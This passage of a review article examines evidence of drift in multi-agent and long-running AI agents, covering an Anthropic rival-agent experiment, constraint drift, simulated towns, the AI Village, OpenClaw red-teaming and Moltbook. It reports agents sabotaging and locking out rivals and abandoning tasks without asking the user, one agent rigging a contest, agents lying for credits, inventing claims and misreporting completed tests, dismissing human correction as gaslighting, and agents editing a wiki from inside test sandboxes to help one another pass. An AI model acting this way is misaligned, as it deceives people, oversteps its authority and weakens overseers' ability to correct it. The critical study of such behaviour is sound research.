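Anthropic also tested what happens when agents have conflicting goals. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began undoing one another's work and protecting their own, then became more aggressive, disguising their programs and sometimes locking rivals out of the system. An episode could end when one agent won by force, when all but one gave up, or when all three agreed to a truce.

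With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never ended. But greater ability didn't reliably make agents more peaceful. In some episodes with Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. An episode that counts as a truce may therefore still have involved serious sabotage.

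The agents were still pursuing their assigned goals when they sabotaged each other, so the sabotage isn't evidence of goal drift. Their behaviour changed because they mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, and many stopped fighting once they understood the situation. The truces are harder to classify. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to decide which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their user had assigned. One agent also looked for a contest that would seem neutral but favour its own language. Abandoning an impossible task may have been the best decision, but the agents made it without asking the person who had set the task.

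The design made conflict almost inevitable, so the experiment can't show how common such disputes are. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but doesn't say how often that behaviour occurs.

### How a group loses a restriction

A group can also stop following a rule because the rule never reaches the agent that needs it. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this constraint drift. They consider a rule to be working only if it is available when the agent acts, applies to the permission the agent is using, can be checked against the action's effects, and leaves enough evidence for someone to verify it later.

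Suppose a user asks a group of agents to fix a login fault and forbids them to delete anything outside the login folder. The lead agent condenses the request into a note that mentions the fault, omits the restriction and adds "clean up irrelevant files". A second agent receives only the note. It finds a failing test in another folder, decides it is irrelevant and deletes it. The remaining tests pass, so a third agent approves the work. Every agent followed the text it received, and the final report shows no problem.

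Li and colleagues describe other failures besides this loss of a restriction from memory. An agent with permission to read a file may pass on a task in words that imply permission to edit it. A secret key may appear in a message between agents, even if it never appears in the final answer. Records may show that an agent deleted a file but not whether anyone had authorised it. And if a group learns from successful work, it may come to favour methods that ignore a restriction because they finish more tasks.

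A restriction can get lost over many handoffs even if each handoff is unlikely to drop it. If the chance of dropping it is 5% per handoff and nobody restores it, the restriction has a 60% chance of surviving ten handoffs and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. If every agent instead receives the user's original wording, an omission by one agent doesn't affect the next.

Li and colleagues propose storing restrictions in a signed record outside the agents' conversation and checking every important action against it. This works well for rules about which files an agent may delete, but is harder to apply to a rule such as "do not mislead customers", because the checking program would have to judge what a message implies. Li and colleagues present the system as an illustration, not a complete solution.

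This position paper argues mainly from earlier work, but it includes a replay of cases from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks. In the replay, filtering only the final answers left private information exposed in the agents' internal channels. This supports the claim that testers should examine more than the final output, but it doesn't show how quickly restrictions disappear during a long run.

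One alternative is to have another agent watch the group and correct it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five agents with different roles that searched for answers to factual questions. At each handoff, the supervising agent could add a note or send the work back.

They trained the supervisor by trying several interventions at the same point in a task and comparing each result with the result of not intervening. Suppose the group would score 0.4 if left alone, 0.7 after one note and 0.3 after another. The average size of the two changes is 0.2, so intervening at that point matters a fair amount. The supervisor learned to recognise such points and to choose the first note over the second. The table shows average scores out of 100 on seven sets of questions.

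| Supervision of the group | Score | Agent turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, about a quarter of turns | 41.4 | 13.5 |
| Trained, about a quarter of turns | 46.4 | 10.4 |
| Untrained, every handoff | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained, every handoff | 47.8 | 11.9 |

A supervisor that intervenes badly is worse than having no supervisor. The same untrained model had slightly improved a single agent's score, by 1.8 points, so a supervisor that helps one agent may not help a group.

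Shen and colleagues try to correct what they call goal drift, by which they mean a temporary task displacing the overall one. For example, a checking agent may keep rejecting good answers because it is focused on finding faults. The tasks in their experiment take about nine turns without supervision, so the results are weak evidence about whether goals change over days. The higher scores with a supervisor also don't prove that it corrected drift, since it might have suggested better places to search.

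### The claim that drift begins after 73 interactions

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses a simulation to give what look like the most precise figures on drift in groups. Rath modelled 847 workflows with the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models from 2024, and doesn't report observations of real agents at work. In the simulation, detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

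The paper doesn't publish the parameters that determine how simulated agents change, so readers can't trace the median of 73 to particular assumptions. Rath does describe the stability score behind that figure, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines 12 measures, including the similarity of answers, the order in which agents use tools, the length of outputs and the rate of human intervention. The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and the score covers a moving window of 50 interactions.

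The timing of onset depends heavily on what counts as drift. The median of 73 uses a score below 0.85. The paper's method section instead requires a score below 0.75 in three consecutive windows, and its classification of drift types uses a score below 0.70 for more than 100 interactions. In the simulation, stability at first falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions, and the untreated systems in one test start at 0.94. If the decline continued at that rate, the score would cross each threshold at these points:

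| Threshold | Interactions before the score falls below it |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 56 |
| 0.75 | 119 |
| 0.70 | 150 |

The reported median of 73 interactions may also partly reflect how soon the method can detect drift. The method uses 50-interaction windows, and the first one that excludes the baseline period finishes at interaction 70. A quarter of the simulated cases show drift by interaction 52, when any full window must still include much of the baseline period.

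Some of the evidence of harm is circular, because the stability score includes human intervention as one of its measures, and Rath then finds that systems with low scores need about three times as much human intervention. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean worse work, since an agent that finds a shorter way to do a task becomes less consistent with its baseline. A very small p-value is easy to get in a simulation, because the researcher can generate more cases until even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

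Rath's explanations sometimes go further than the numbers. For example, he calls response consistency, which fell by 45%, the most resilient part of the score, though the part that degraded fastest fell by only 46%. He also finds that simulated systems with long-term memory keep more of their stability, which would matter for self-modifying agents if it were true of real systems. The 12 measures could be useful for monitoring a real group, but the simulated figures aren't evidence of how often or how soon real groups drift.

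### Interaction and self-modification together

None of these experiments varies both interaction and self-modification. Doing so would require testing agents alone and in groups, each with and without the ability to modify themselves. Wang and colleagues combined both features in closed systems built on Qwen3-8B but didn't test either one separately.

Anthropic's comparison of ways to find software vulnerabilities comes somewhat closer. A swarm of 45 agents shared a forum, built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of fault. Running on Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents working independently found 21. But the swarm used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while each independent agent had an assigned area. About half of the swarm's findings were outside those areas. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference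 came from communication rather than from the tools, the extra computation or the freedom to choose where to look.

Interaction and self-modification could plausibly strengthen each other's effects. In the naming game, agents that never changed their letter could convert a whole group, while ordinary agents adapted to their partners. An agent that writes a bad lesson into its instruction file may become similarly fixed, and so may any agent that copies the file. But agents that still follow the original rule might instead persuade the altered agent to remove its edit.

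## Unattended runs lasting days or weeks in simulated and laboratory settings

Drift has more time to appear in runs that last days or weeks than in short group experiments, but more other things can change too, such as agents dropping out, owners rewriting instructions, and the surroundings getting better or worse. Researchers have described three such runs in detail. In a simulated town, crime rose after the first days, but there is no evidence on whether self-modification contributed. In the other two runs, people intervened too often for the agents to count as unattended.

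### A simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same map, rules, roles and starting resources.

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies in the simulation if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. It can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. They have to maintain their influence too, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to do this, though it describes physical violence as criminal.

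Each agent has three kinds of persistent memory: an automatic log of events, a diary the agent writes, and a record of its relationships. It can add or delete long-term memories and edit its "soul", a list of core beliefs meant to override the rest of its context. With a 70% vote, a town can amend its constitution, add or remove agents, or adopt a tool that an agent programmed. The agents can't retrain their models, rewrite their assigned role descriptions, or change the program that decides which actions are possible in each place.

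### What the crime totals measure

A company post on the same experiment, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives the number of crimes in one representative run of each town. The paper defines crimes as successful punches, thefts and arson attacks.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead after about four days) |
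| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

The totals depend heavily on how long the agents survived. Averaged over ten agents, the Grok total for four days and the Gemini total for 15 days both come to about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. The Grok agents were probably more violent, because they were dying throughout those four days, which left fewer than ten to commit the crimes. GPT-5-mini's low total doesn't indicate a healthy town, because its agents failed to do what they needed to survive.

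Deaths also make the results from the mixed town harder to interpret, because crime levelled off at about the time seven agents died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime had reached saturation or that the group had developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that few agents were left to commit crimes or be victims of them.

Each of these crimes was available to the agents as a ready-made tool. The arson tool's description reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One agent's role is to create conflict, including through physical confrontation, and another's is to take what it can. Some of the crime may therefore be role-play. But every town had the same roles and tools, so the large differences between towns probably reflect the models. Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports the same overall pattern, though it published figures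 for only one run of each.

Neither account draws causal conclusions about the models. The post still concludes that formally verified safety systems, which use mathematical proof to guarantee that software keeps to certain limits, must become a foundation of autonomous AI. This may be good advice, but the experiment didn't test it, because none of the five towns had such a system. A system that blocked arson also wouldn't stop agents from lying to one another.

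### Did the towns get worse over time?

The crime totals don't show whether behaviour changed after the first day, but the paper also includes daily counts from a classifier, a language model that looked for possible violations in all 70,489 logged actions. These are the average numbers of flagged violations per day:

| Town | 29 March–2 April | 3–8 April | 9–14 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 | 63 | 79 |
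| Mixed | 14 | 57 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80 | 15 flags on 3 April, then none | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.8 | 4 flags in two days, then none | – |

Much of the difference between towns existed from the start. On the first date, the classifier flagged 51 actions in the Grok town, 14 in the Gemini town, 5 in the mixed town and none in the other two. The first fights in the Grok town broke out within hours.

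The Gemini town did get worse. The classifier also counts failed attempts and mentions of a crime, so later flags could partly reflect agents writing about earlier offences. But when Akkil and colleagues checked the classifier, it had flagged every use of the punching, theft and arson tools, so the number of flags is an upper limit on the number of crimes. There were 14 flags on 29 March and 15 on 30 March, probably the first full day, so neither day had more than about 15 crimes. The remaining 15 dates therefore had at least 654 of the 683 crimes, or about 44 a day. If both counts describe the same run, crime became roughly three times as frequent after the second day.

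All ten Gemini agents survived, so a change in the group's make-up can't explain the rise in crime. The agents may have needed time to meet one another and find the tools. They may also have built up grudges, since their memories recorded every conflict, or the town may have become harsher as thefts left agents short of credits. Researchers could separate these explanations by erasing the agents' memories halfway through and leaving the town as it was. If crime stayed high, the state of the town would be the more likely cause.

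The Claude town also changed, although it recorded no crimes. The classifier flagged nothing for the first nine days, then 29 acts of deception over the last eight. The town's financial records confirmed 18 of them. In a typical case, an agent that still had credits told several others that it had none and would soon shut down, and asked each of them for a credit. The other 11 were part of declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the town would react.

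The 29 flags came from only about six episodes. If six independent episodes were equally likely to fall on any of the 17 dates, all six would fall within the last eight about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence that honesty declined. The episodes may not be independent, because an agent that obtains credits by lying has a reason to lie again, and nobody predicted the pattern in advance. The agents might also have lied just as readily in the first week if they had been equally short of credits.

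### Claude agents among other models

Emergence AI claims that Claude agents broke the rules only in the mixed town. Its post suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, which both accounts call normative drift.

The paper's details make the claim much weaker. Of the two Claude agents in the mixed town, Lovely committed no violations and Kade committed three, all on the tenth day. A Gemini agent called Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and twice burned the library. Kade threatened Flora once, then stole from Flora twice. The company's definition of crime doesn't include threats, so by that measure Kade committed two crimes.

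Kade may not have learned anything from its neighbours. An agent that always retaliates after enough provocation would commit no crimes in a peaceful town, and nobody in the Claude town burned down anyone's home. Retaliation is still a safety problem, but it isn't evidence that Kade's standards changed. Researchers could test this better by moving Kade, with its memories intact, to a peaceful town and seeing whether it stole there. They could also put a fresh Claude agent in Kade's position just after the fires.

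A single outburst could also have happened in the mixed town by chance. The two Claude agents there took 8,168 actions. In the all-Claude town, the agent with Kade's role took 1,826 actions, so the whole town took roughly 18,000 if the other nine agents were about as active. If an outburst was equally likely at any of these actions, it had a 31% chance of happening in the mixed town.

There is better evidence that living in the mixed town made other agents behave less badly. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. The rate for Gemini agents fell slightly, from 5.3% to 4.2%. If every model had kept its rate from the single-model town, the agents in the mixed town would have committed about 385 violations, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

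One possible reason is that the Grok agents had fewer violent neighbours to retaliate against. In the all-Grok town, agents often retaliated against one another in chains of punches, threats and thefts. However, the comparison covers only three Grok agents in one run. The post also gives the mixed town's total as 352 crimes, not 237, and neither account explains the difference. With the higher total, most of the apparent improvement would disappear.

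### Lasting habits in the AI Village

The AI Village has run for much longer, and its agents work on the real internet. AI Digest, an initiative that tracks AI capabilities, started it in April 2025 with four agents working two hours each weekday. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that by 2026 it had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer, and all share a group chat. The organisers set a new goal every few weeks, such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise.

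After 40 actions, an agent adds whatever it considers worth keeping to its memory file, then starts a new session with the updated file. When the file gets too long, the agent shortens it. According to an AI Village description of the system, this memory carries over from one goal to the next. The agents therefore modify their own harness every day.

The AI Village team's review of 2025 describes a large improvement over the year. Agents in the spring invented contacts and abandoned their goals, while those in the winter mostly stayed on task. But the review compares different models, such as o3 with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. Much else changed too. According to AI Digest, for example, the organisers lengthened the working day, retired Grok 4, set a new goal and added GPT-5.1 within about four weeks in autumn 2025.

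Evidence of drift has to come from an agent that kept the same model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a possible example. During the merchandise competition, it repeatedly clicked in the wrong place and recorded the failures in its memory as computer faults. It then expected more faults, believed for about two weeks that it was trapped, and published a plea for help. In 2026 it was still reporting an attack on its file system, which AI Digest attributes to an ordinary disk problem.

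The team asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have developed the same habit, but nobody can tell because the Village runs only one copy of each model. According to the review, o3 and GPT-5 also both neglected their goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. A habit shared by two models from the same company more likely comes from their training than from one agent's history, although the models could also have picked it up from each other.

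A false claim about the charity Heifer International shows more clearly how an error can build up in memory. The agents had made a website that helps people check which benefits they can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer sent a polite rejection, probably an automatic one. Kozobarich reports that the agents treated this reply as evidence that their website was useful and saved it in memory to mention in all future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the website to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

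The agents' own edits to their memory helped cause this lasting change. What they claimed changed, but their goal of promoting the website stayed the same. They also didn't need months of memory to start exaggerating. In an earlier task, Claude Opus 4 said it had completed more than 50 tests when it had done only a fraction of them.

The team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to make something up and then did. The team reported only the total. Monthly counts for agents that kept the same model and did similar work would show whether such fabrication became more common.

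### How often people intervened

People took part in the Village's group chat until partway through the merchandise competition. After that, the organisers mostly intervened to set goals and to help when agents gave up or got stuck, but they also corrected bad behaviour. They stopped agents from misleading an experiment's participants about payment and ethics approval. When Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing invented claims, the organisers told the agents not to contact people unprompted. They also removed o3 after it spent months spreading false information.

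An unattended group would not have had this help, so bad habits might last longer there than in the Village. But correction doesn't always work. The agents once spent a day searching for a document that didn't exist, and when people told them it didn't exist, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that describes this as the moment the agents chose to trust their shared experience over official statements. An agent that reads this history could become harder to correct.

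Shapira and colleagues' two-week study of OpenClaw agents involved even more intervention. Four of its six agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All had persistent memory and email accounts, and used the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers talked to the agents, and the organisers encouraged the researchers to try to break them.

For example, a researcher pressed Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to delete a confidential email. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so it eventually reset its entire email setup, but the message remained on the provider's server. Another researcher accused Ash of violating his privacy, claimed to be short of time, and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.

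Both failures are serious, but both followed directly from what someone said to the agent and could have happened on the first day. The researchers also tried different attacks on different days, so a failure near the end might only mean that someone had found a better attack. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that particular failures can happen, which takes only one example, and didn't try to estimate how often they occur. They also didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people access to an agent's chat channels.

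The owners also kept changing the agents. Shapira and colleagues report that an instruction to check email and respond when appropriate took several days to get right because the agent kept answering messages it had already answered. An OpenClaw upgrade during the study also fixed faults in scheduled tasks. A difference in the agents' behavior between the first and last days could therefore come from the owners' changes, the attackers, the upgrade or the agents' own edits.

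The researchers could have measured drift by keeping a second set of agents that did ordinary work and that nobody attacked. They could have given both sets the same test on the first day and at the end, and compared the results. The study is good evidence that people can push long-running agents into harmful behaviour, but it provides little evidence about what the agents would do if left alone.

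### What the agents did with their freedom to modify themselves

The agents in the five simulated towns could create tools, but they added only two and used them nine times in total. They changed their shared rules much more. The Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution, the mixed town 15 and the Gemini town 12. In the Claude town, 98% of votes were in favour.

One of these rules may have encouraged deception. On the first day, the Claude agents voted to require that all public research claims be testable. Akkil and colleagues link the town's later rewards for testing claims to the experiments in which agents deliberately spread falsehoods. If they are right, a sensible rule the agents wrote led to behaviour the town's original rules prohibited. Researchers could check this by running the same town without letting the agents amend the constitution.

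Shared rules can also grow long enough to distract agents from their task. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents ended up spending more time on procedure than on policy. At about six characters per word, the final version was roughly three times OpenClaw's default limit for an instruction file.

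Agents in the Village have also used self-modification to correct errors. Around May 2026, AI Digest had them rebuild their memory systems. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote tests to check whether it could retrieve what it had stored, and the tests revealed defects. After confusing dates, DeepSeek-V3.2 designed a way to avoid doing so again. The agents also agreed on a common index that lets each find the others' notes.

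A shared index could spread errors as easily as corrections, but only if the agents read what they find in it. Kozobarich observed that the agents write guides and lists of lessons but seldom return to them. A saved lesson has no effect on behaviour unless a later session loads it, so counting edits would overstate how much the agents have changed.

The organisers could also have measured the effect of self-modification when the memory systems were rebuilt. If half of the agents had kept their old systems during the next goal, the organisers could have compared how often each half repeated old mistakes or made false claims. The two halves would have needed separate chats and files to stop them influencing each other.

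## Observations of agents on the public internet and in real deployments

The public internet has far more agents than the simulated towns or the AI Village, so researchers can follow tens of thousands at once, including those that never do anything newsworthy. Most of this evidence comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It suggests that an agent's writing becomes more repetitive over several weeks, but it doesn't show that the agents became less safe. Many owners also kept adjusting their agents, so the agents weren't strictly unattended.

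### How Moltbook works and what became of it

Moltbook resembles Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent takes part through a Moltbook skill that its owner installs in OpenClaw. The skill contains instructions for the agent to download a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and follow it. The agent then looks at the feed and may comment or post.

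More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. The press reported posts in which agents founded a religion, claimed to be conscious and declared humanity obsolete. A security breach then took the site offline for about 44 hours.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which uses data collected until 6 October, reports that the number of active agents on Moltbook peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. Of the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook said had registered, only about 185,000 ever posted or commented. In October the site still received roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents.

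Most agents left early. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had been silent for more than two days when data collection ended on 9 March. That measure could count an agent that posts once a week as having left, but the later fall in activity confirms that most did leave. Any study that follows agents for a month or more therefore describes the minority that stayed, whose owners may have been unusually attentive.

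### Who wrote the posts?

A fault in Moltbook's database let outsiders post as any agent, and owners could always tell their agents what to say. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate this human influence from automatic activity using the timing of posts. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, and prompts from a person would make the timing irregular.

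Li measures how irregularly an agent posts using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.30. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classifies as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he classifies as influenced by people. He also traced six viral phenomena to their first posters and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts that posted irregularly, Moltbook's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

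Irregular timing is weak evidence of a human author, though. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents were irregular, yet they typically acted every few minutes or more often. One made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which only a script could do. Li's best check doesn't establish human authorship either. When Moltbook came back online, every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand, and irregular agents returned first. This suggests that their owners were attentive, but attentive owners don't necessarily write the posts.

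Nobody can say what share of Moltbook's content came from people, so a surprising post is poor evidence about agents unless its origin is known.

### Do agents adapt to the group?

Two studies of Moltbook's first weeks seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) finds that agents barely respond to one another, while *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that they respond strongly to upvotes and converge on local norms. Both studies use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, but they compare different things.

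Li, Li and Zhou split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half and average the embeddings in each. Their measure of drift is

$$D_a = 1 - \cos(c_a^{\text{early}},\, c_a^{\text{late}}),$$

where $c_a^{\text{early}}$ and $c_a^{\text{late}}$ are the two averages for agent $a$. It is 0 if the average meaning stayed the same. The shifts were generally modest and had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

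They then tested for social influence by checking whether an agent's next block of posts moved towards the most upvoted posts in the previous block and away from the least upvoted ones. The result was almost the same when they shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post also had no visible effect, since an agent's next 20 posts came no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day.

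Feng and colleagues compare agents' posts with the descriptions in their profiles. Across 9,214 agents, average similarity fell from 0.345 before an agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of agents showed a decline. The researchers conclude that rewards pull agents away from their stated identity.

This comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of time. In another test by Feng and colleagues, which didn't involve rewards, average similarity to the profile fell from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 over its first week, perhaps because new agents start by introducing themselves. Suppose the similarity of an agent's first ten posts falls by 0.02 per post, from 0.40 to 0.22. Wherever one divides the series, the later posts average 0.10 less than the earlier ones, so the most upvoted post would seem to cause a drop even if votes had no effect. Repeating the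 comparison with a randomly chosen post for each agent would show how much of the decline is related to votes.

Spam adds to the problem because an agent that began posting it would seem to abandon its profile, regardless of the votes it had received. This spam, automated posts that create units of a cryptocurrency token, made up 57% of all posts in the *MoltNet* data and 96% of those on 9 February.

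The evidence that upvotes make agents post more is also weak. Feng and colleagues found that the agents with the most upvotes overall made about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one. But an agent that posts once a day for 30 days, and whose most upvoted post comes on day 10, makes two-thirds of its posts afterwards without changing its pace.

To look for norms, Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts within each submolt and gave a language model the ten posts nearest the centre of each group. In 69% of submolts, the model classified at least one group as having a clear norm. Because these posts were chosen for their similarity, they would often seem to follow a norm. The method finds recurring patterns, including spam templates, but doesn't test whether agents moved towards them. Li, Li and Zhou did track the similarity between neighbouring posts each day, and found that it rose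 for about three days and then stayed level.

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from what each study measures. Suppose an agent whose profile mentions gardening gets many upvotes for a post about roses, then starts writing about computer memory. Feng and colleagues would count this as drift after a reward, while Li, Li and Zhou would find no adaptation because the agent moved away from what had earned it votes, and both would be correct.

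The finding of little adaptation rests on better comparisons, with shuffled votes and random posts as baselines. However, it covers only the first few weeks, and average meaning is a crude measure of behaviour. An agent could become much more willing to reveal passwords without noticeably changing the topics it writes about.

The two sides also differ on whether agents enforce norms. Feng and colleagues found 305 complaints among 886 posts that discussed the token spam. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of enforcement, and only 0.016% of the comments in their data had a downvote. These findings are compatible if a few agents complained and almost none downvoted. 305 complaints is a small number on a site with more than a million posts.

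### Changes that came from Moltbook's own instructions

Moltbook's operators could change what its agents did by editing the files those agents downloaded. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of these files and found six changes. The table shows three of them.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | 32.9 actions on the first day | 4.0 |
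| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main submolt | 24,055 such posts a day | 4,167 |
| About 1 March | New checklist, which discourages posting just because time has passed | 33,868 posts a day on the whole site | 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that firm limits work immediately and that agents ignore mild advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. This is plausible, but the numbers support it less well than they seem to. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in the main submolt fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means that posts there on all other subjects also fell by about 79%, and the ban can't explain most of that drop.

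The February limits have a similar problem. They allowed 20 comments on the first day, yet new agents went from an average of about 29 comments to fewer than one. Nearly three times as many agents joined after the change, during the wave of token spam, and they may have been a different kind of agent, with many possibly existing only to post that spam.

If the operators edit an agent's instructions and its behaviour changes as they intended, the change is neither drift nor self-modification, but a study that compares early and late February could mistake it for either.

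### Agents that repeat themselves more as they age

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) contains the longest measurement of individual agents, covering 30,076 regular posters from January to June 2026. For each week, the researchers calculated the average distance in meaning between an agent's own posts and comments. The distance is 0 for identical texts and about 0.89 for two unrelated Reddit posts.

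Moltbook agents had a narrow range from the start. Among those observed for at least eight weeks, the average distance was 0.49, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users measured in the same way. The distance fell by 0.013 a week during an agent's first four weeks on the site, or about 0.04 between the first week and the fourth. Reddit users showed no such decline.

Lai and colleagues also compared newer and older agents within the same calendar week. Older agents were still more repetitive, by 0.010 for each week of age. A change to Moltbook's checklist can't easily explain this difference, because it would affect agents of all ages at once. The result is therefore better evidence of change with age than a comparison of February with May.

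Agents also became slightly more similar to one another, but this effect was about a fifth as large and less certain. Neither finding contradicts Li, Li and Zhou. An agent can narrow its range while the average meaning of its posts stays the same, and new arrivals can keep the whole site varied while each older agent becomes more repetitive.

Of 2,612 agents observed for at least four weeks, only 65% became more repetitive, compared with the 50% expected if the changes were random. The increase was statistically significant for only 13%, though a real trend is hard to detect from a few weekly values per agent.

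| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and Zhou | Average meaning of an agent's earlier and later posts | Modest shifts in no common direction |
| Feng and colleagues | Similarity to the agent's profile before and after its most upvoted post | Fell from 0.345 to 0.256 |
| Lai and colleagues | Variety within an agent's output each week | Fell by 0.013 a week over the first four weeks |

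Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners whose agents' output differed from that of most other agents. Fifty had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. When one agent began to repeat itself, its owner widened its subject from food prices to finance. Another owner warned that an agent with a single task eventually loses interest in anything else. Owners who value variety may therefore have prevented some narrowing, while others may have caused it by assigning narrow tasks.

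These data can't show how much the agents' own edits contributed to any drift, because Moltbook's public record includes posts, comments, votes and profiles but not the memory and instruction files on owners' computers. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook's agents as having their own memory, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues say they have no persistent memory across sessions. Whether an agent has persistent memory probably depends on how its owner set it up.

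Some site-wide patterns on Moltbook hardly changed in eight months. De Marzo and colleagues found that, long after the launch, a discussion with ten times as many comments still got about six times as many upvotes. On Reddit, it gets roughly ten times as many. Interest in a Moltbook post also faded in the same way in samples from seven different months. These findings show no drift in how attention spreads, but the same patterns could hold even if all the agents had turned to fraud.

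### Selected posts as evidence of safety decay

Wang and colleagues use Moltbook to support their theorem about isolated groups that retrain themselves. They describe three kinds of failure on the site: agents agree on false claims, safety rules gradually weaken over long conversations, and exchanges become repetitive. Their analysis, which they call qualitative, relies on selected posts and has no baseline.

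Examples of alarming posts can't show that agents are declining, because a decline is a change in the rate of failures. If one post in 10,000 is alarming and that rate never changes, a site with a million posts still has 100 alarming ones to quote. To show a decline, researchers would need to count failures per thousand posts as agents age, preferably comparing them with the same models running outside Moltbook.

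Selected examples can mislead here because a few accounts produced much of the worst material. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran an automated classifier on about 2.5 million posts and comments, and it marked 27.6% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten of the 30,528 accounts produced a fifth of those. A researcher could take every example in a paper from these ten accounts, and their owners may have set them up to behave that way from the first day.

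Each of the three failures also has a simpler explanation. Scripts that post the same token command thousands of times produce repetition without any agent getting worse. Agents may agree with a false claim on their first day because models often go along with what they read. If a long conversation weakens an agent's refusals, clearing the session might restore them, but the theorem is about permanent losses from retraining. People may also have written the posts in all three cases. The posts may illustrate real weaknesses, but they don't show that safety declined or that isolation caused the problem.

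### A group that remembers through a shared page

A group of agents can develop lasting habits even when each agent runs only briefly. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied thousands of agents that found a small public wiki in June 2026. The agents were taking a timed test and discovered that they could edit the wiki from inside their sandboxes, the restricted environments they ran in. They began using it to help one another pass, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards.

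The wiki's records contain what each agent wrote and what it could see beforehand. De Marzo and colleagues found that simple models in which agents copy whatever is visible reproduced most of the group's structure, including how many agents gathered on a page and which parts they used to build their names. Copying also easily explains why pages were internally consistent but differed from one another. The first few entries on a page set a pattern that later visitors follow, and different pages start with different entries.

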